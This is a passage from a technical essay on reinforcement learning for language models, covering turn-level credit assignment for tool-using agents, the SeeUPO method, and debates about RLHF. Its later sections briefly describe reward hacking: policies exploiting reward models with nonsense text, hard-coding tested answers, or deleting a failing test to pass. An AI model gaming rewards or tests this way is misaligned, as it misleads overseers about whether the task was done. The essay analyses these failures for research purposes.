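The table gives the credit that each turn receives at γ = 1.

| Method | Turn 1, wrong tool | Turn 2, reads code | Turn 3, repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exchange: reward minus V(x) | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Turn-level: reward minus V(h_k) | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
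| Turn-level: exact advantage | −0.4 | 0 | +0.7 |

Whole-exchange credit makes the wrong tool call more probable. So does the turn-level method in the middle row, because the return from turn 1 onwards is still the final reward. Correcting the sign requires an estimate of how good the action was, Q(h_k, a_k), not just the turn-level MDP. As in a single response, all three methods give the right gradient on average and differ in noise.

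The exact advantages add up to 0.3, but the reward exceeded the initial expectation by 0.4. The missing 0.1 is luck. After the clean-up call the policy could expect a value of 0.2, and the helpful reply raised it to 0.3. In a single response every change in value comes from a token that the policy chose, so the exact advantages account for the whole difference. Once outside text enters, part of the change belongs to nobody's decision:

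$$V(h_{k+1}) - V(h_k) = \underbrace{Q(h_k, a_k) - V(h_k)}_{\text{the policy's choice}} + \underbrace{V(h_{k+1}) - Q(h_k, a_k)}_{\text{the reply}}$$

This holds at γ = 1 when the turn has no reward of its own. The part of the change in value due to the reply averages zero, so attributing the whole change to the policy adds noise but no bias.

In the two-level version, an accurate critic gives every token in turn 1 the advantage −0.4. ArCHer has an optional token-level baseline that predicts the turn's advantage from the tokens written so far. Each token's credit is then the turn's advantage minus the prediction made before that token. Suppose the turn consists of sensible planning, the name of the wrong tool, and a few closing tokens. The baseline predicts 0 until the tool's name appears and −0.4 afterwards, so the closing tokens get 0, but the planning tokens still get −0.4. Removing the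 blame from the planning tokens would require exact token advantages, which are 0 for the planning and −0.4 for the tool's name.

### How long these exchanges are

Equal credit gets noisier as more decisions share one score, and exchanges with tools contain many decisions. Zhang models a reasoning task as a token-level MDP with one output, and an agent's task as a partially observable problem at the turn level. Inside each turn, the question of which tokens mattered remains. The survey covers work up to July 2026 and gives these typical sizes:

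| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated shopping and household tasks | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

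A checker can often verify a line of algebra, but whether a search query was good depends on what the search returns. A failed action may also have been a sensible attempt to get information, and scoring only the outcome would treat it the same as a blunder.

The signal-to-noise ratio per action depends on the number of turns, the baseline, and how much the outputs vary. Zhang estimates at one point that 100 turns make this ratio about 100 times worse than one turn, but later says, more accurately, that no multiplier depends on length alone.

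Experiments in *GEM* suggest that turn-level credit helps most when the environment supplies rewards along the way. Liu and colleagues compared GRPO over the whole exchange with turn-level PPO and REINFORCE in eight environments. GRPO did reasonably well on the three single-turn tasks but fell behind in the guessing game and Sudoku, which have rewards on each turn. The gap was smaller for mathematics with a Python tool and questions with a search tool, where rewards are sparser. PPO got the best score on the harder Sudoku, the reverse of what Venkatraman and colleagues found with a token-level critic, but did poorly at Minesweeper. The rewards and the level of the critic may both have mattered to the Sudoku results, but neither experiment varied them separately.

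### SeeUPO: updating the last turn first

Hu, Fu and colleagues claim in *SeeUPO* (February 2026) that, in tasks with several turns, no mainstream algorithm both works without a critic and is guaranteed to converge to the best policy. PPO has the guarantee only if its critic is perfect. GRPO, GSPO and RLOO need no critic but, according to the paper, lose the guarantee.

They argue that group methods use the wrong baseline. These methods compare every turn with the group's average reward, which estimates V(x), but turn k should be compared with V(h_k). In the coding task, V(h₃) is 0.3 and the group average is about 0.6. An output in turn 3 that succeeds half the time is better than the policy's average there, but its average credit is about 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

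The error V(h_k) − V(x) is harmless for plain REINFORCE because it depends only on the history and so averages out like any baseline. PPO's clipping prevents this by setting the gradient of some outputs to zero and leaving others unchanged. The size of the resulting gradient error is unclear, but it is zero on the first update from a batch, when all probability ratios are 1, and should stay small while clipping is rare.

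The objection to RLOO is weaker. Hu and colleagues prove that REINFORCE with a group baseline has an unbiased gradient and converges in any finite-horizon MDP at γ = 1, including multi-turn tasks. They don't extend this guarantee to RLOO in multi-turn tasks because they consider γ = 1 hard to satisfy there. But their method also maximises an undiscounted total, and their benchmarks give a single reward at the end. A developer who wants a discount can apply it to that reward before training.

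SeeUPO treats each turn as a separate "virtual agent" and all the agents as a team with one shared reward. One iteration works as follows:

1. Sample several exchanges for each task (eight in the experiments). Each exchange's credit is its reward minus the group average.
2. Update the policy on the outputs of the last turn only, with PPO's clipped objective.
3. Multiply each exchange's credit by the probability ratio of its last output, new policy over old.
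4. Update on the turn before, with the corrected credit, and continue back to turn 1.

*Backward induction* solves the turns from last to first. Nothing follows the last turn, so choosing its output is a contextual bandit problem with the history as context. Solving this problem fixes the value of every history before the last turn, which makes the previous turn a bandit problem too.

The correction in step 3 does less for credit than the paper implies. In the coding task, the exchange starts with a credit of +0.4. If the update to turn 3 makes the repair 1.2 times as probable, the wrong tool call in turn 1 gets at least +0.48, more than under GRPO. The increase is right on average, because a wrong call lowers the expected reward less when the policy repairs the damage more often. But the correction never changes the sign of the credit, so a single exchange still can't show that turn 1 was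 a mistake.

By the theorem, any policy to which the training sequence converges is globally optimal. This assumes accurate advantages, an exact solution of each update, a separate policy for each turn, and no state transitions, so the reward depends only on the initial task and the policy's own outputs. Tools that always give the same reply to the same sequence of calls satisfy the last assumption if the policy can see everything relevant in the initial task. Users, live websites and hidden targets violate it, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases in which the bandit reduction fails. Backward induction also works with random replies that the policy reads, and the proof could probably be extended to them.

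The requirement for separate policies is harder to meet. All turns share one network, so an update on turn 1 also changes the policy for turn 3, which the theorem treats as finished. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a large network has enough capacity to behave differently in different turns. Even with that capacity, an update for one turn can still change behavior in another.

They trained two 14-billion-parameter models on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps that the model operates through code, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of function calling. Exchanges had at most ten steps. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over four attempts per task.

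| Method | AppWorld, Qwen2.5 | BFCL, Qwen2.5 | AppWorld, Qwen3 | BFCL, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.8 | 25.5 | 20.2 | 40.3 |
| PPO | 40.8 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 43.8 |
| GRPO | 35.5 | 46.3 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| GSPO | 24.1 | 50.8 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| SeeUPO | 50.9 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 58.0 |

SeeUPO beat the best alternative in every setting, by 4.5 to 23 points. GRPO and GSPO collapsed during training on AppWorld with Qwen2.5. A SeeUPO training step took about 1.5 times as long as a GRPO or GSPO step on the same eight GPUs, while PPO needed sixteen.

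It is less certain that the theory explains the gains. With Qwen3 on AppWorld, updating the turns in their natural order scored 56.1 per cent, so most of the lead over GRPO didn't depend on updating them in reverse. A random order scored 33.3 per cent. SeeUPO also standardises advantages over the batch. Without this step it scored 39.9 per cent, about the same as GRPO, but on BFCL it still led GRPO by almost ten points. The comparison also omits RLOO, the critic-free method with a proof at γ = 1. Every algorithm used a clipping range of 0.2, hundreds of times as wide as the range GSPO's developers chose, so GSPO probably ran with almost no clipping.

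### Restarting after a tool has acted

Exact credit for a turn requires Q(h_k, a_k). For plain text, a program can measure such values by restarting from a stored prefix. In the coding task, restarting before turn 3 also requires returning the environment to its state at that point, with the settings file missing.

Feeding the transcript to the model in a fresh environment would overestimate the value of the history and assign too little blame to turn 1. The history would record a deletion, but the file would still exist, so an output that fixed the bug without restoring the file would pass the tests. Replaying the earlier outputs from the beginning doesn't reliably work either, since the clean-up tool might return "done" this time and produce a different history.

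Zhang separates three operations that papers tend to call by one name: feeding the text to the model again, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the external environment from a saved copy. For a program in a sandbox, the saved copy must include files, databases, running processes and the state of any simulated user. A developer can build this for simulated apps, but nobody can recall a sent email or restore an earlier version of a live website.

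The other obstacle is computation. Sampling several completions from every turn takes computation that grows with the square of the number of turns, provided the completions don't branch again. Liu and colleagues overstate this growth when they call it exponential, but the total is still large. Zhang cites a SWE-bench set-up that averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Sampling nine continuations from before each of 64 turns would add the equivalent of about 290 full-length exchanges, and each continuation would have to run the tools again.

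Whole-exchange methods such as GRPO only need to restart from the same starting point, which a simulated environment allows. A live user can't have the same conversation repeatedly, so a learned critic becomes attractive despite its errors. Zhang describes AgentPRM, which trains a turn-level critic on the critic's own estimates at later turns to avoid re-running the environment, and reports eight times the sample efficiency of labelling each step by running continuations from it. Other methods use a language model to predict how the exchange would have gone after a different output. This takes few resources, but its accuracy depends on how well the model predicts the environment.

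Zhang also proves that text alone can be insufficient to determine whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose an operator restarts a server exactly when a warning light is on, and the task always succeeds. The logs include the restarts and the outcomes but not the light. Perhaps restarting always works, and leaving the server alone works only when the light is off. Or perhaps leaving it alone always works, and restarting works only when the light is on. The logs would be identical in both cases. But if the light is on half the time, restarting raises the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 50 in the second.

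The proof depends on an actor who reacts to something outside the recorded text. A policy that trains on its own exchanges doesn't do this, because it sees only the history and samples its output from that history alone. Given the history, its choice is therefore independent of the light. Comparing many of its exchanges shows the average effect of its choices, which is why policy gradients remain valid under partial observability. The problem does arise when training on recordings of people, who could see the light.

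## Is RLHF "barely reinforcement learning"?

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote that RLHF is "just barely RL". His complaint was that the score comes from a network that imitates human judgments and is only a stand-in for what people want. The phrase also fits a different complaint, that no environment responds to the model's answer, because the episode ends once the answer is scored. Fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other, so they need separate tests.

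### Go with human judges

Karpathy compares RLHF with AlphaGo, the Go program from DeepMind, which played simulated games against itself, learned from who won, and went on to beat the best human players. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM* reports the thought experiment in which he trains AlphaGo by RLHF instead:

1. Show people pairs of board positions and ask which they like better.
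2. Collect about 100,000 comparisons and train a reward model to imitate them. Karpathy calls this model a "vibe check".
3. Use reinforcement learning to find moves that lead to positions with high scores.

He expected this to fail for two reasons. First, people's preferences could be misleading, since liking a position is different from winning from it. Second, and much worse, he thought training would soon find strange positions, unlike any in the comparisons, that the reward model happens to score very highly.

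Karpathy thought language models had both problems. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog, Karpathy calls the reward "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans". His example of the second problem is a model that starts answering many prompts with "the the the the" because the reward model rates that text as excellent. Developers therefore stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand updates. He still thought RLHF was worth doing, mainly because people find it easier to pick the best of several poems about paperclips than to write a good one.

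Karpathy's thought experiment, Go with human judges, keeps the board, the opponent and the long series of moves, and changes only the reward. If this version of Go is barely reinforcement learning, the reason can't be a missing environment. Karpathy counts Go's constrained dynamics among the things that make reinforcement learning easier in Go.

The experiment is harsher than RLHF in one respect. Its judges look at unfinished games, so their judgements are forecasts of who will win, which are value estimates of the kind a critic would make. In RLHF, the labellers see the finished response. A Go developer could also keep winning as the reward and use the human scores only as a shaping potential, which wouldn't change the best policy against a given opponent. The harm comes from throwing away the result of the game. Karpathy was pointing at the difficulty that a summary or a joke has no such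 result to keep.

### The complaint that nothing responds

The environment complaint appears in descriptions of the one-step formulation. Lambert lists "No state transitions exist" among the main changes that RLHF makes to standard reinforcement learning, and finds the result very distinct from the traditional kind. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) avoids the word "trajectory" for a model's response, to prevent confusion with the term's meaning in reinforcement learning. Neither goes as far as Karpathy's phrase, but the argument that would get there runs:

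1. In reinforcement learning, an action affects the states that the learner meets later.
2. In RLHF, a response doesn't affect the next prompt.
3. So RLHF is not reinforcement learning, or only barely.

The second premise is true of prompts, but it supports the argument only if the response is the action. If the token is the action instead, three of the six differences in Lambert's table comparing standard reinforcement learning with RLHF disappear: state transitions, actions and episode length. A fourth row contrasts frequent rewards with a single reward for the response, but AlphaGo also learned from one result per game. A fifth contrasts a randomly initialised policy with a pretrained one, but the first version of AlphaGo began by imitating the moves of human experts. (Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did start from random play.) The sixth row, the learned reward, is still a difference between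 RLHF and AlphaGo. Another is that Go has an opponent, which in AlphaGo's training games was another copy of the program.

Sutton and Barto's textbook, the usual authority for the first premise, partly supports both sides. It places contextual bandits between simple bandits and what it calls the full reinforcement learning problem. The learner has to match actions to situations, as in the full problem, but each action affects only the immediate reward, as in a simple bandit. By this account, one-step RLHF falls short of the full problem because of the property in premise 1.

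But the textbook also counts any method suited to the full reinforcement learning problem as a reinforcement learning method, and REINFORCE and PPO qualify whatever task a developer gives them. Its chapter on bandits includes a small version of REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline. So RLHF applies reinforcement learning methods to a problem one step short of the full one. I think this settles the question of the name, as far as a textbook can.

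A stricter version of premise 1 would require the environment to respond with something the learner couldn't have worked out in advance. That would exclude the Rubik's cube, as the bandit reduction showed earlier. But Sutton and Barto use the same puzzle to argue that someone may know exactly how it works and still face a hard learning problem. They draw the boundary between learner and environment at the limit of the learner's control, not its knowledge. By that definition, a prefix is part of the environment, because the policy can add to it but can't take back a token it has written.

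The complaint does describe a real gap in what the policy practises. In the bandit view, the learner doesn't have to explore how the environment behaves, which Kaufmann and colleagues count as an advantage. But a model trained only on single responses never practises reading an error message, seeing that its guess was wrong and trying something else. It still has to explore among responses, which is hard when there are about 10¹¹³ possible responses of 24 tokens, and *One Framework to Rule Them All* regards this exploration as the core difficulty of contextual bandits.

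### Is a learned reward less real?

Karpathy's own argument can be set out in the same way:

1. The reward model imitates human judgements, and these are not the actual objective.
2. Training against it eventually finds responses that score highly and are bad.
3. So RLHF works only in small doses and is barely reinforcement learning.

The last clause doesn't follow from the premises. Neither the bandit nor the MDP definition restricts where the reward comes from. Sutton and Barto require only that the learner can't control how the reward is computed. A frozen reward model meets that condition because the policy can't alter the model, though it can search for text that the model misjudges. The claim about small doses is separate and more useful.

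Premise 1 holds better for some tasks than for others. Karpathy asks how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, answering an ambiguous question about a software installation, telling a joke, or rewriting Java code in Python.

- For the joke, people's amusement is close to being the objective, so a rater's preference is a noisy measurement of the right thing.
- The Java program is at the other extreme. It can supply its own test, because a checker can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Whether the Python is readable remains a matter of taste.
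- The installation question has a checkable part (does the command work?) and a part that depends on what the user meant.
- For the summary, a rater who hasn't read the article carefully may reward a fluent mistake.

Premise 2 is true under strong optimisation, but the strength matters a great deal. Suppose that one response in a million from the reference policy is nonsense that the reward model loves, and that it scores 5 points more than everything else. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives this share of nonsense in its output:

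| β | Share of nonsense |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 0.36 | about half |
| 0.2 | more than 99.99% |

The same flawed reward model is nearly harmless at β = 1 and disastrous at β = 0.2. Longer training can't move the policy past the optimum for a given β, so Karpathy's limit on the number of updates matters only when the penalty is weak, where stopping early has a similar effect to raising β. However, the penalty protects only against text that the reference policy rarely produces. If raters prefer a confident tone and the reference policy often sounds confident, a moderate β won't prevent that error. A large β also limits the improvements people want. AlphaGo had no such trade-off, because a higher probability of winning was always an improvement.

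The obvious fix is to retrain the reward model on the bad examples. Karpathy objects that each new version has new weaknesses, though he later allowed that they might get harder to find. Lambert and Calandra describe a second feedback loop, in which developers train new reward models on data from users of the deployed system. OpenAI did this to reduce evasive and long-winded answers in ChatGPT. Over this longer loop, the model's responses do have later consequences, because they become training data for the next reward model.

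A policy can exploit its reward even when that reward isn't learned. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, imagines a different Go program that plays only against people hired online, from beginners to experts, rather than against itself. Its reward is actually winning the game. Byrnes expects the program to learn these particular players' weaknesses, including odd strategies that would never have occurred to them. It could do so without learning to play well against anyone else. Beating these players is a proxy for playing good Go, just as pleasing a particular group of raters is a proxy for giving good answers.

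Byrnes uses the example to show a difference from RLHF, where a rater who wants some behaviour can simply approve of it. An opponent who wants the program to play in a certain style can encourage that style only by losing on purpose. Losing on purpose has no effect if the program was already sure to win, and it is a clumsy way to reward a style that shows only over many moves. A learned reward therefore gives people more control over what the policy learns, but it relies on a network that the policy can fool.

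### Changing one thing at a time

The two complaints define a two-by-two table. The columns show whether the policy acts once or reads replies and acts again, and the rows show whether a trained model or a checker supplies the reward.

| | One response | Many turns or moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned reward** | InstructGPT | Karpathy's Go with human judges; tool-using agents that another model grades |
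| **Checked reward** | DeepSeek-R1, main stage | AlphaGo; tool-using agents that must pass tests |

InstructGPT and AlphaGo differ both in their reward and in whether an episode is a single response, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. DeepSeek-R1 is more informative because it changes the reward but keeps the single response. According to Lambert, its large-scale reinforcement learning stage ran "until convergence", whereas Karpathy thought RLHF could run for only a few hundred or thousand updates. For an earlier model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning first, and the model learned to write long chains of reasoning.

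That is good evidence for Karpathy's diagnosis and against the environment complaint, because better rewards made long, productive training possible while the task remained a contextual bandit. However, Lambert notes in *The Rise of Reasoning Models* that the main ideas behind verifiable rewards are older than R1 and that, according to several sources, the training became viable only with pretrained models from about 2024 onwards. The better rewards were probably necessary, but they weren't enough on their own.

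Christiano and colleagues provided an example of the opposite change in 2017, when they successfully trained simulated robots and Atari programs with a learned reward in an environment that responded. People can see whether a robot is running properly, so their comparisons carried good information. Most people can't tell who is ahead in a Go game, so Karpathy's pessimism about using human judges is reasonable there, but it depends on how well people can judge the task.

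Lambert also says verifiable rewards avoid the reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task) that occurs in RLHF. This goes too far, since a program with the tested answers hard-coded would pass the tests in his own Fibonacci example. A checker doesn't have the strange blind spots that lead a reward model to score "the the the" highly, but it gives full reward to anything that passes its tests, even when a person would easily spot the cheat.

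### Production-grade training since 2024

Karpathy also wrote, in a sentence Willison quotes, that nobody had convincingly shown "production-grade *actual* RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. He called the task difficult but not impossible in principle. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, the following month, and DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Over the next fifteen months, by Lambert's account, the focus moved quickly from mathematics and code to agents. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 added reinforcement learning for agent tasks in July 2025, DeepSeek V3.2 combined reasoning with tool use that December, and by April 2026 several openly available models were built for long runs with tools. Reinforcement learning on language models is now production-grade and large-scale.

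The "open domain" part of Karpathy's claim is harder to assess. He contrasted RLHF with Go, where the reward is easy to evaluate and impossible to game. Mathematics problems with known answers are closer to Go than to open-ended tasks such as writing a joke, and most of the early progress came from such problems. For other tasks, developers combine sources of reward. Lambert describes mixtures of checkers, preference models and rubrics (lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade an answer), and says that a clean split between learned and checked rewards is rare in practice. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, with both RLHF and verifiable rewards in several environments. A narrower form of Karpathy's claim therefore still holds. For open-ended writing, these recipes still rely on a model's judgement and have no reward equivalent to winning at Go.

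It may matter less than he expected if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning on text alone improved how Xiaomi's MiMo-VL and Mistral's Magistral performed on tasks with images. But vision benchmarks also have checkable answers, so this is only weak evidence that skills carry over to writing jokes and summaries.

Karpathy remains unconvinced. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM* reports that in 2025 he called reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, though he expected this kind of training to keep growing. He also saw promise in interactive environments, where a model acts and sees what happens. Interaction is the other axis of the table, and his 2024 post hardly touched on it. In his view, the main obstacle is building a large and varied collection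 of such environments.

### Supervision "through a straw"

Later in 2025 Karpathy made a third complaint, which applies to every cell of the table. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him how people learn from ten years of running a business when the result comes only at the end. Karpathy answered with the example of a model that tries a math problem a hundred times and gets it right three times. Training then makes every token in the three successful attempts more probable, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". He said a person would review the solution and work out which parts had gone well.

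A yes-or-no outcome gives at most 1 bit of information about a response that may run to thousands of tokens. It gives that much when the policy solves the problem half the time, but only about 0.19 bits when the policy solves it 3 per cent of the time. Lambert finds that many developers keep only the problems that their model solves about 20 to 80 per cent of the time, where each attempt gives at least 0.72 bits.

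Karpathy's description leaves out the failures, which also affect training. With the group's average of 0.03 as the baseline, each success has an advantage of 0.97 and each failure −0.03. Suppose a wrong turn appears in one of the three successes and in 60 of the 97 failures. Its total credit is 0.97 − 1.80 = −0.83, so training makes it less probable. If by chance it had appeared in only 20 of the failures, the total would be +0.37, and training would make it more probable. With only three successes, such accidents are common. Karpathy is therefore right that the estimate is noisy, but it isn't systematically wrong, as the evidence on unequal credit also showed.

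Patel asked why developers don't reward each step of a solution. Karpathy replied that there is no obvious automatic way to grade a partial solution, and that the language models labs use as judges can be fooled. In one case he described, the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score because the solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which was absent from the judge's training data and which it rated as certainly correct. He thought training against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

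Feedback on each step gives the model more information, but it can bring back the 2024 complaint about learned rewards because it usually comes from another learned model. VinePPO avoids this by restarting from intermediate steps and using only the checker, but this requires much more sampling. Lambert describes a newer compromise, which Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash. Developers train a specialist model for each domain, partly by reinforcement learning, and then train a single student on its own responses while the specialists score every token. This gives the student far more information per response, and Xiaomi reports that it matches its strongest teacher in every domain. But the scores measure agreement with a teacher, so they don't reward the student for finding a better answer than the teacher would.

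### Human judgement as a ceiling

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the corresponding argument about human teachers in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Sutton is a co-author of the standard textbook, and Silver led the work on AlphaGo. In the passage that Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*, copies out, they object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert looks at an action and decides whether it is good. Their argument has this form:

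1. The expert judges the action before its consequences are known.
2. A good action that the expert underrates therefore gets a low reward.
3. So the policy can't learn to prefer it, and the expert's judgement becomes an "impenetrable ceiling".

The standard illustration is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. A reward model trained on those commentators' judgements would have discouraged the move.

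The argument is sound for a policy that fits such a reward perfectly, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. People can recognise better work than they can produce, as Karpathy's paperclip poems suggest, so a policy can exceed its raters' own writing before it reaches the limit of their judgement. The ceiling also applies only to *pre*judgement, where people rate an output before seeing its consequences, and not to all human feedback. For example, a user who reports the next day that a repair worked is measuring a consequence.

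Silver and Sutton add that RLHF "side-stepped the need for value functions" by relying on human experts, as quoted in Byrnes's reply, *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*. Taken literally, this is wrong about InstructGPT, since PPO trains a critic, which is a value function. The claim makes more sense for long tasks, where a rater who approves the first step of a plan is predicting how the plan will turn out, like the judges of unfinished Go games. A value function learned from results would make that prediction instead.

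Their remedy is "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. This connects the two complaints, because a reward can measure consequences only if something produces them. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* presents the essay as a call for systems that improve by acting in the world, but the essay's leading example requires less interaction than that suggests. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, the new era began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after continual interaction with a formal proving system. A proof checker always gives the same reply to the same proof step, so writing the whole proof as a single action would have the same best expected reward as writing it step by step. The replies may well make learning faster. AlphaProof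 differs from RLHF in that the checker accepts a valid proof even if no mathematician would have thought of it.

Raters' judgement also blocks actions that deserve to be blocked, so replacing the raters has a drawback that the ceiling metaphor leaves out. Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests. If the checker counts only failures, it gives the same reward for an ingenious repair as for deleting the failing test. A rater who reads the change would mark down the deletion, but might also mark down the repair.
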